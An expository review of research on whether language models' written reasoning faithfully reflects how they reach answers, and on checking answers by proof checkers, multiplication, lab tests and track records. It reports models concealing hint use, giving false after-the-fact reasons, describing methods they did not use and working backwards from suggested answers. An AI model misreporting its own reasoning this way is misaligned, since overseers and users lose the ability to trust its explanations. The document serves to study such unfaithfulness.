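METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B with clues that required reasoning. In 21,272 runs, it found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done badly on the simple hints used by Chen and colleagues.

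This result rests on a lenient standard. METR counted a chain as faithful if the model either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". If the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to get 23, the chain passes even though the dream is invented. The models did not reliably admit that their answers came from a clue, even when the clues were hard. So when a model needs its written steps, they nearly always appear in the chain, but the model's account of where they came from may still be false. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues regularly, and this may have made the models readier to discuss them.

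For many purposes the lenient standard is enough. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well when the clue was so simple that the solver needed no written reasoning to use it. Use of a clue is easy to detect when the chain reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without solving it.

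Gema and colleagues had much less success with a similar approach. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna to score how far each answer had been fitted to the user's preference. Given one answer that followed the preference and one that didn't count as following it, the model scored the first higher only about 71% to 73% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Letting it read the chain as well as the answer raised this by at most two points, and made no detectable difference when the preference had come through a tool. The two results probably differ partly because of the questions. METR's problems were too hard for the models to solve, so a model that used the clue had no genuine solution to show, but on a contested political question a model can always find respectable arguments for the side it has taken.

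The embolism assistant is closer to the second situation. It could copy a colleague's guess without writing out any reasoning, and it could cite the good evidence for the diagnosis in the record instead of the guess. A reader would therefore find no gap between the explanation and the answer.

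## Testing an explanation by changing the reasoning or looking inside the model

Hint tests reveal little about the reasons an explanation does give, such as the heart rate and oxygen level in the embolism case. To find out whether stated reasons affected an answer, researchers can alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or examine or alter the model's internal workings.

### Deleting a step

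*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man whose kidneys are failing two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. A model writes eleven steps of reasoning and diagnoses cholesterol embolization syndrome, in which fragments of cholesterol block small arteries. Step 3 cites a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Someone could test whether the diagnosis depends on step 3 by deleting it and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

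Basu and Chakraborty split a model's reasoning into sentences, then delete each one in turn and give the model the question again with all the other sentences. The *necessity* of the steps is the share of deletions that change the answer. On 486 medical exam questions, Claude Opus 4.6-R answered 93.4% correctly, and deleting a step changed its answer only 1.7% of the time. Its reasoning averaged about six sentences, so perhaps one answer in ten changed after at least one deletion.

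Reasoning can matter to an answer even when deleting any single step leaves the answer unchanged, so it doesn't follow that such reasoning is "decorative", as Basu and Chakraborty call it. Suppose two witnesses tell a jury that they saw the defendant leave the bank with the money, and the jury would convict on the word of either. Striking out either witness's testimony alone would not change the verdict, but that wouldn't show that the jury had ignored both. A diagnosis is often like this, because several findings may point to the same disease. Claude could also see the question throughout, so if the experimenters deleted a step about the eosinophils, it could still read the count in the patient's history.

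A model's memory can also support its answer. Barez and colleagues mention a model that had explained why the square root of 144 is 12. It still answered 12 after experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", possibly because it remembered the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty reply to this objection with a calculation that reverses an inequality. If a model has k independent routes to an answer, they argue, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But if necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by the necessity, so the model has *at most* 1,000 routes and may well have two. Two routes would be enough to explain even a necessity of zero, since the model could always use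 the other one.

Some of their own results fit the redundancy explanation well. Deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when a made-up review contained a single cue, but 35% of the time when the cues conflicted, as in a review that praised the story and criticised the acting. Losing one piece of evidence matters more when the remaining evidence is mixed.

High necessity is not always a good sign either. Deleting a step changed 91% to 93% of the answers that two DeepSeek-R1 models gave to school maths problems, and those models were plausibly working the problems out in writing. But deletions also changed 73.2% of Nemotron-Ultra's answers to medical questions, and it got only 26.2% of those questions right. A model that is close to guessing may change its answer after almost any edit. To tell whether an answer depends on the deleted step or is just unstable, an experimenter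 would need to know how often it changes after a harmless edit, such as a slight rewording.

### Replacing the reasoning with filler

Deleting one step at a time can't show whether the reasoning as a whole matters. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning *scaffolding* when it improves a model's answers even though no single step is necessary. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5, which solved 96% of the school maths problems with written reasoning and 2% without it, although deleting a step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. But without written reasoning, Kimi also scored just 3% at telling positive reviews from negative ones, where guessing would score about 50%. Something other than a lack of reasoning must have lowered that score, and may have lowered the maths score too.

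A more direct test is to replace the whole chain of thought with meaningless filler, such as dots, and ask for the answer again. If the answer changes, the model needed something in the text. If it stays the same, the question alone was enough, though the model may still have used the text when it had it.

When a model's reasoning is replaced with filler, the filler's length determines what is removed. Mouseli and Moayedi used rows of dots as long as the original reasoning, which removed the content but kept the extra computation. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that had failed a hint test because they didn't mention the hint, and replaced each with a single "...", which removed both. With the professor hint, the answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, and usually in fewer than 20% for two other small models. Some of these chains therefore affected the answer, but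 the test can't show whether the words or the extra computation mattered.

### Inserting a thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added reasoning instead of removing it. They asked three open-weight reasoning models for 50 different lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included one particular item in each list, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then inserted into the model's thinking text a thought that it should leave that item out, and the model continued as if it had written the thought itself.

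Some planted thoughts contained a mild reason for leaving Einstein off the list, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Others contained an extreme reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The experimenters then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Kept the item: mild reason | Kept the item: extreme reason | Disclosed the mild reason | Disclosed the extreme reason |
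|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Without a planted thought, all three models kept the item more than 99% of the time, so the thinking text can steer the answer. But when asked, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

The disclosure rates are hard to interpret because each planted thought contained an instruction as well as a reason. Qwen3-235B excluded the item about equally often whichever reason was planted, so the instruction alone may have caused the exclusion. A model that doesn't cite a hatred of humans may therefore be omitting a reason that had no effect, although a faithful reply would still have mentioned the decision to exclude Einstein.

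Hao and colleagues also appear to have asked the follow-up question in all 30,000 runs, even when the item was on the list. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of the runs with a mild reason. If none of those runs counted as disclosure, it disclosed the reason in about 63% of the runs where it left the item out. The same correction raises its disclosure rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%, so that result is much more reliable. In a separate case study, the experimenters told DeepSeek-R1 that users couldn't see its thinking without its permission, which may have discouraged disclosure. If the main runs used the same instruction, this may also have lowered their disclosure rates.

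Hao and colleagues tested whether the false replies had a common cause by comparing Qwen3-8B's internal activity with patterns that earlier work had linked to flattery, evil and dishonesty. Flattery matched most closely, with a correlation of up to 0.56. This is weak evidence of deception, since a model might show the same pattern whenever it answers a user politely.

The experiment is most useful for separating two things people call the model's explanation. One is the thinking text, which came before the list and helped produce it. The other is the reply to "why?", which came afterwards and was often wrong about what had happened. A doctor who asks an AI assistant to justify a diagnosis it has already given gets the second kind.

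### Making the model forget a step

Deleting a sentence from a model's written reasoning doesn't remove the information from the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to remove it by briefly retraining the model so that it becomes less likely to write that sentence. They then ask the question again and have the model answer without written reasoning. If the answer changes, they call that reasoning step faithful, because the information in it was helping to produce the answer even when the model didn't write it down. They call an explanation faithful if at least one of its steps is faithful.

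Retraining can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the step. Tutek and colleagues therefore check how much less likely the sentence has become, whether the model still gives the same answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset, and whether its MMLU score has dropped. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tested on science questions, the sentences became 43.2% less likely on average. The model gave the same answers to 98.3% of the other questions, and its MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

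When the answer doesn't change after retraining, Tutek and colleagues see three possibilities: the retraining failed to remove the information, the model had another route to the answer, or the explanation was unfaithful. They conclude that their method gives a lower bound on faithfulness. That bound holds only if the retraining never changes an answer by accident, but it sometimes may.

Zaman and Srivastava applied the method to explanations that had failed a hint test. With the professor hint, between 65.1% and 94.1% of Llama-3.2-3B's explanations passed, depending on the dataset. For gemma-3-4b-it, the highest figure was 33.6%, and in that case the retraining also changed 7.5% of the answers to other questions. If each explanation had five steps, and forgetting any one of them had a 7.5% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 32% of explanations (1 − 0.925⁵) would pass by accident.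 Gemma's result could therefore be mostly noise, but accidental changes can't explain Llama's, because retraining changed fewer than 3% of its answers to other questions.

In a separate study by Tutek and colleagues, people did not find the steps that mattered most by this measure to be especially plausible support for the answer. This suggests that a doctor couldn't identify the important steps just by reading them. Unlearning would also have limited use in the embolism case. It might remove the general knowledge that clots can cause a fast heart rate, but this patient's heart rate is in the record, not in the model's memory.

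### Splitting the effect of a cue

A hint can affect an answer directly or through the reasoning that the model writes after seeing it. *Causal mediation analysis* tries to measure how much of the effect takes each path. Zaman and Srivastava have the model write one chain of thought for the original question and another for the question with the hint. They then mix the questions and chains, and record the probability p that the model gives to the hinted answer:

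direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted chain) − p(original question, original chain)

Suppose p is 10% with the original question and chain. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises p to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 percentage points. Keeping the original question but using the chain written after the hint raises p to 50%, so the indirect effect is 40 points. With both the hint and the new chain, p might be 90%. The total effect would then be 80 points, 10 more than the sum of the direct and indirect effects, because the hint and the new chain reinforce each other.

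Zaman and Srivastava looked only at chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, they found an indirect effect for all three of their small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger when the question's metadata gave the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the answer. They suggest that a model can copy an answer from metadata without any reasoning, but has to do more than copy when the cue is subtle and visual.

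They take the indirect effect as evidence that these chains aren't purely rationalisation after the fact, but a rationalisation could have an indirect effect too. If a model decides on (B) because of a hint and then writes a persuasive argument for (B), that argument may well persuade the same model when the hint is removed. In the embolism case, an assistant might be swayed by its own argument about heart rate and oxygen even though it wrote that argument only because of the colleague's guess. Mediation shows that the text can influence the answer, but the text may still misreport where the answer came from.

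### Looking for an early decision

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason, the reasoning is more likely to be a rationalisation. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested for this by interrupting models after each reasoning step and asking for an answer. They recorded the probability the model gave at each point to its eventual answer. If that probability stays flat, this suggests the model decided early, while a rise suggests the reasoning helped it reach the answer.

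The test questions were multiple-choice and mostly required common sense, analysis or scientific knowledge. Ordinary chat models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 25% of cases, and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did so in 24%. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning changed their answer in 65% of cases, and their confidence often rose sharply only at the last step.

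A model whose confidence in its answer stays flat as it reasons may still have considered the alternatives and returned to its first answer, so flat confidence doesn't prove rationalisation. Rising confidence doesn't show that the explanation is faithful either. In some imitation-trained models, confidence in a hinted answer rose during chains of thought that never acknowledged the hint. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was confident in the hinted answer from the start. Its chain had less influence on the answer than those models' chains did, even when it acknowledged the hint.

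Researchers can look for an early decision without interrupting the model by using a *probe*, a simple program trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Esakkiraja and colleagues in which probes found models' decisions in their activations before the models had written any reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar evidence of an early bias towards yes or no. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. An early decision may also still be open to change, just as a doctor may suspect a clot as soon as she sees a patient but be ready to change her mind when the test results arrive.

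Zaman and Srivastava used a related method, the *logit lens*, which translates activations at each layer of a model into the words they most favour. Even in chains that never mentioned the professor, the method revealed hint-related words such as "Stanford". These tended to appear near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The hint seems to have remained active while the model was writing, though a reader could not have known this from the chain.

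### Attribution graphs and 36 + 59

An *attribution graph* traces the steps a model takes from a particular input to its output. To make one, researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of *features*, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as numbers near 60. The graph shows which features were active and how they affected one another. To check it, researchers can suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as expected.

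Barez and colleagues recount a well-known example from a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The model used two pathways at once. One estimated the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together, an estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1.

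The answer was right, and the school method is a good reason to accept it, but the model had used a different method. It probably learned to add from seeing many sums and learned to explain addition from seeing how people explain it, and its training may not have connected the two.

In another example from the same study, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with 0.8 as an intermediate value and 4 as the answer. Its internal activity indicated that it had started from the suggested 4 and worked backwards to find an intermediate value that would produce it. To a reader, the derivation would have looked like an independent calculation confirming the suggestion.

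Few readers could do this kind of analysis themselves. It requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't provide for their leading models. Barez and colleagues also note that the most detailed methods require a lot of resources and scale poorly.

### Tests that change what they measure

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) give evidence that editing a model's reasoning can change how it reaches its answer. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in small steps. For 111 + 435, it would write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They might change the 511 in the second sum to 611. If the model relies on the written number, it should now write 641.

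Across all the steps tested, edits like this had the expected effect only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the altered number about half the time and the original number otherwise. These results could mean that the model often ignores its written steps.

But the model may have been using the written numbers until the experimenters introduced an error. Kang and colleagues looked at *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. They recorded attention patterns from normal runs and forced the model to use them while it processed an edited step. For the second sum, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it could adjust its attention freely. When they imposed patterns from other edited runs instead, the figure was 14.7%, so the increase didn't come merely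 from fixing the attention. The model seems to rely on the written number in normal runs and to draw on it less when it looks wrong. But fixing the attention is also an intervention, so 73.3% may not be the normal rate of reliance either.

This is another reason not to treat an unchanged answer as proof that the model didn't use a step. Barez and colleagues worry that a changed answer can also mislead, because an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write. The model may then behave unpredictably because the text is strange, not because the step mattered. Hao and colleagues' planted outbursts about hating humans are an obvious example of such text. Mediation is less prone to this problem because the model wrote both chains, although one of them no longer matches the question.

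Kang and colleagues also let the tested model continue after an edit to its reasoning. A language model sorted the resulting 3,072 reasoning chains. In 66.6% of them, the tested model openly corrected the error, and in 11.7% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 15.7% it added an unnecessary step that got it back to the right answer, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. In the remaining 6.0% it gave the right answer even though its steps led to a different one. For 148 + 753, for example, its steps led to 601, but it answered 901.

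That last pattern is *silent error correction*. The model that miscalculated the longest side of a triangle did the same thing with its own error. Kang and colleagues' percentages cover only planted errors, so they don't measure how often silent correction occurs in normal use.

### Three failures and the tests that expose them

Barez and colleagues list three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, give a test for each, and judge what the chain is still good for. Two of their judgements need qualifying. They say the answer is correct after a silent correction, where the model fixes an error without mentioning it, but a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't assume this. They also call a chain that hides a shortcut "lossy, not false", but the model's account of adding 36 + 59 is false if it says the model carried the 1 and the model never did.

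| Failure | Test that exposes it | What a reader may still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a biased answer and rationalises it | Remove or change the suspected influence, such as a hint or the order of the options, and ask again | The explanation is misleading about how the model reached its answer. Facts it cites may still support the answer if they are true |
| The model makes an error in its steps and silently corrects it | Check whether each step, and then the answer, follows from what came before. This needs no access to the model | The answer did not come from the steps as written. It may be right, but those steps do not support it |
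| The model takes a shortcut that it does not state | Examine the model's internals, for example with an attribution graph. The text may look flawless | The steps may be a good argument for the answer, once someone has checked them. They are not a reliable guide to the method the model used |

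## Checking the answer without relying on the explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but anyone who doubts its answer can do the sum themselves. They can then believe the answer on the basis of their own arithmetic, and the model's account no longer matters. Few answers are this easy to check, and some checks leave much more room for error than others.

### Multiplying two numbers

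RSA-896 is a 270-digit number, and finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it is a public code-breaking challenge. Stephen Weis found them in September 2026, using Claude to adapt existing software. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics chip), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Checking the result takes one multiplication. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both 135-digit factors, and a computer can multiply them in far less than a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

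An answer like this is *self-certifying*, because it contains everything people need to check it. The factors would be just as certain if a software bug had produced them by luck, or if Claude had wrongly described its part in the work.

Whoever checks the answer still relies on the computer's multiplication. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, holds that scientists are generally justified in believing such a product without recalculating it. People understand multiplication far better than they understand a language model, and a sceptic can repeat the calculation on another machine with another program.

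### Checking a proof by machine

A long mathematical proof can contain a mistake that expert readers miss. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a fairly small program, called the *kernel*, can check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written Lean proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of outside experts, who withheld it from the public while they checked it. Checking that each step follows doesn't require knowing how the model found the proof.

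The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it in July 2026. It passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written by another programmer, because each program had a different bug.

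De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's developers fixed the bug and later added four more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it will never accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent and the software that runs con-leche works correctly. Claude wrote the kernel and this proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

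A proof that several independent kernels accept is therefore very unlikely to be invalid. It is easier to make a mistake about what has been proved. Five outside experts reviewed the Yang–Mills proof, and *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, because it didn't establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. No kernel could have found this problem, since kernels check only whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

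Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a simpler example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim would be false. This mistake is fairly harmless, since no sound kernel will accept a proof of a false claim, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous.

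OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Someone who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the code proves the conjecture.

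Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. The statement in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, there is no known claim that anyone has carefully checked them all, and the existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that they are right. This makes sense if most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

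### Testing a protein in the laboratory

In November 2026 OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by its general-purpose GPT-6 models. Each protein was meant to bind to one of five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

Anyone who believed each design would bind would have been wrong about nine times in ten. A process reliabilist would call those beliefs unjustified, however good the model's explanation of each design was. But a biologist who waits for the laboratory result uses a different process, the model combined with the test, which can be reliable even though the model alone isn't.

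The reliability of an answer that passes a test depends on both the generator and the test. Suppose 11 of 100 designs bind, and the test passes 95% of those that bind and 1% of those that don't. On average, about 10.5 good designs and 0.9 bad ones will pass, so 92% of the designs that pass will bind. If the test passes 5% of the bad designs instead, that figure falls to 70%. If only one design in 1,000 binds, even the test with the 1% false-positive rate will pass about ten bad designs for every good one. A weak generator therefore needs a very accurate test. For RSA-896, multiplication is so accurate a test that the factors could come from any source, even random guessing with unlimited time.

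A laboratory test also proves less than it may seem to. For example, a protein that binds its target in a test tube may still be useless or harmful as a drug.

### Discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) makes a general argument from cases like these. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the *context of discovery*, where people come up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, where they assess the reasons to accept it. Duede argues that when an opaque system contributes only to discovery and scientists justify the finding by other means, the system's opacity doesn't affect whether the finding is justified.

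His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to its *signature*, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, when chance would give 25%. This suggested that there was a connection to find. They then worked out which three measurements mattered most to the predictions, used these to define a new quantity called the *slope*, and made a conjecture. A computer search turned up knots that broke it, so they revised it and proved the revised version. For some constant c and every knot K of the kind they studied,

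|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where σ is the signature and vol and inj are two other geometric properties of the knot. In other words, the slope is never further from twice the signature than a limit that the knot's geometry sets. The proof makes no use of the network, so it doesn't matter that the network was opaque or that it was wrong 22% of the time.

The proof doesn't depend on how the mathematicians found the three measurements that mattered. Finding them arguably involved looking inside the network, but Duede replies that the mathematicians could have found the same three by trying different combinations of inputs, though this would have taken longer.

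Duede's other example is less clear-cut. A network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur much better than the existing theory did, scoring 0.85 against the theory's 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Geophysicists then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation. Duede says the improved theory is justified because it fits physical principles and predicts better than the old one. That is right if the geophysicists tested the new theory against real aftershocks. If they had only shown that it matched the network's forecasts, it would have shared any errors in those forecasts.

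Duede accepts that the argument doesn't cover scientists who treat the output itself as the finding. They need some justification for it, so opacity matters. The same is true of a doctor who accepts the embolism assistant's answer without checking it, but not of one who uses the answer as a reason to order a scan.

An answer's origin can also matter for reasons unrelated to its truth. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on, a problem that a proof checker would not have detected.

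### Judging the explanation as an argument

An explanation can misdescribe how a model reached its answer and still be a good argument for that answer. In a *valid* argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A reader who knows the premises are true and follows the steps has an excellent reason to believe the conclusion, however the model reached it. If she believes it for that reason, her belief has doxastic justification even if the model's state does not.

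A bad argument can have a true conclusion. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) considers the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The paper gives a false proof that factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a valid proof with the factors corrected. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

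The same gap appears in OpenAI's long written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two differ. For example, one estimate in the paper controls a function by using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They argue that the Lean code establishes the theorem but not the written argument, though they don't say that the written proof is wrong. Such differences are likely because the AI system usually revises the formal proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check whether it still matches the written one. Mathematicians can ignore the differences if they only want to use the theorem, but not if they want to learn from the paper why it is true.

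A valid argument does little to support an answer if nobody has checked its premises. The models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested sometimes gave different release dates for the same film, each supporting the answer it came with. "Film A came out in 1994 and film B in 1996, so film A is older" is valid, but it gives no reason to believe the conclusion if the model made up the dates.

Most arguments outside mathematics have a further weakness, because they only make their conclusions probable and new information can undo them. A valid deductive argument stays valid whatever else turns out to be true, so it doesn't matter if its author chose the conclusion before the premises. In a medical argument, it can matter. A fast heart rate and low oxygen support a diagnosis of embolism, but the same record might also mention a fever and a cough, which would point towards pneumonia. If the assistant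 settles on embolism first and then picks out the readings that fit, every statement in its explanation can be true and the explanation can still mislead. The doctor therefore has to check what else is in the record, as well as whether the two readings are correct.

### Readers who miss the flaw

Judging an explanation as an argument works only if readers can tell good arguments from bad ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 800 people. Each saw a picture with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the conduct in it was morally acceptable, and a chain of thought supporting the verdict. Some chains were sound. In the others, the researchers had left out a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. The researchers asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they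 would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Chain of thought | Said it contained an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of people who read a chain of reasoning with a missing step didn't report an error. Since 15.5% reported an error even in sound chains, some of those who correctly reported one may have been guessing. People who missed an error of any kind agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who read a sound chain. People who dislike a verdict may look harder for faults, so this doesn't prove that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless.

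The researchers also varied the chain's tone. When it used words such as "definitely" and "obviously", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for the neutral version and 50.4% for one with words such as "might" and "perhaps". Readers trusted the confident version no more than the neutral one. These percentages seem to include people who read sound chains, since the three flawed kinds alone would give a higher average, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, so a confident tone probably hid some real flaws.

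Moral verdicts are especially hard to check, because readers bring their own opinions and can't look up the answer. A doctor reading about heart rates might do better. The result is still worrying for medical explanations, because the flaw readers missed most often was an omission. Omitted evidence against a diagnosis could be just as hard to notice.

Using another model as the reader helps only partly. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, which caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. When they told a model specifically to look for missing steps, it found 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the sound chains.

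### When the answer key is wrong

People often check an answer against an expert's, but if the expert has made a mistake, a correct answer can look wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics with unpublished solutions, so models could not have memorised them. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, though several of its answers at first looked wrong because they differed from the reference solutions. The Chinese site 虎嗅网 reports in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) that when the researchers showed Astra those solutions, it still responded that the humans had made the mistakes. Several of the physicists who had set the problems then rechecked their calculations and found small errors.

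The change to the key was justified because the physicists could rework the calculations and find the errors themselves. Park and colleagues' readers often failed to do this, but the physicists were experts who knew where to look, and each problem had a definite answer. The model's confidence was no reason to change the key, since models also defend wrong answers.

Answer keys are often wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, all of which had flaws, including incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Faults in the benchmarks themselves accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts audited.

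As models improve, a disagreement with the answer key becomes weaker evidence against the model. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of problems, the key is wrong on 4%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the key is about twice as likely as the model to be wrong. But if people recheck only the disagreements, they will miss any mistake that the model and the key share, and the model's score can only go up.

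### Answers that nobody can check in time

Some answers can be checked reliably only after someone has to act on them. Anyone can check a forecast of a year's aftershocks once the year is over, but a city has to decide before then whether to keep people out of damaged buildings. A scan can usually show whether a patient has a clot in the lung, but a doctor whose patient is collapsing may have to give the drugs first. She can still read the assistant's argument and look at the record, but she can't wait for a scan that would show whether the answer is right regardless of how reliable the assistant is.

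Other answers have no agreed test. People who know every fact relevant to a county board's vote on resettling refugees can still disagree about how it should vote. When a decision is about particular people, they may also be owed reasons as well as a correct result. Some scientific answers can't be tested for now either. 虎嗅网 notes that detecting quantum effects in gravity would take machines far beyond present technology, so an AI system could produce a consistent theory of quantum gravity that nobody can test. A proof checker could confirm that the theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of the world.

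When nobody can check an answer before acting on it, the main evidence left may be how often the system has been right in cases that people could check.

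## Relying on a track record when the answer cannot be checked

The doctor who can't wait for a scan may still know how accurate the assistant has been. Suppose it diagnosed a pulmonary embolism in 100 earlier patients, and scans later confirmed 97 of those diagnoses. She could trust its next diagnosis much as she trusts a thermometer, without understanding how either works. Reliabilists have the simplest account of why that track record might be enough to justify her belief.

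### Goldman's theory and its use for computers

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, tried to explain why people count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, without using terms such as "good grounds" that already contain the idea of justification. He argued that several theories went wrong by ignoring what causes a belief. One held that a belief is justified if anyone who holds it must be right. A mathematical truth can't be false, so under this theory someone would be justified in believing a complicated theorem even if he had reached it by hopelessly confused reasoning. Goldman concluded that justification depends on the process that produces or sustains a belief.

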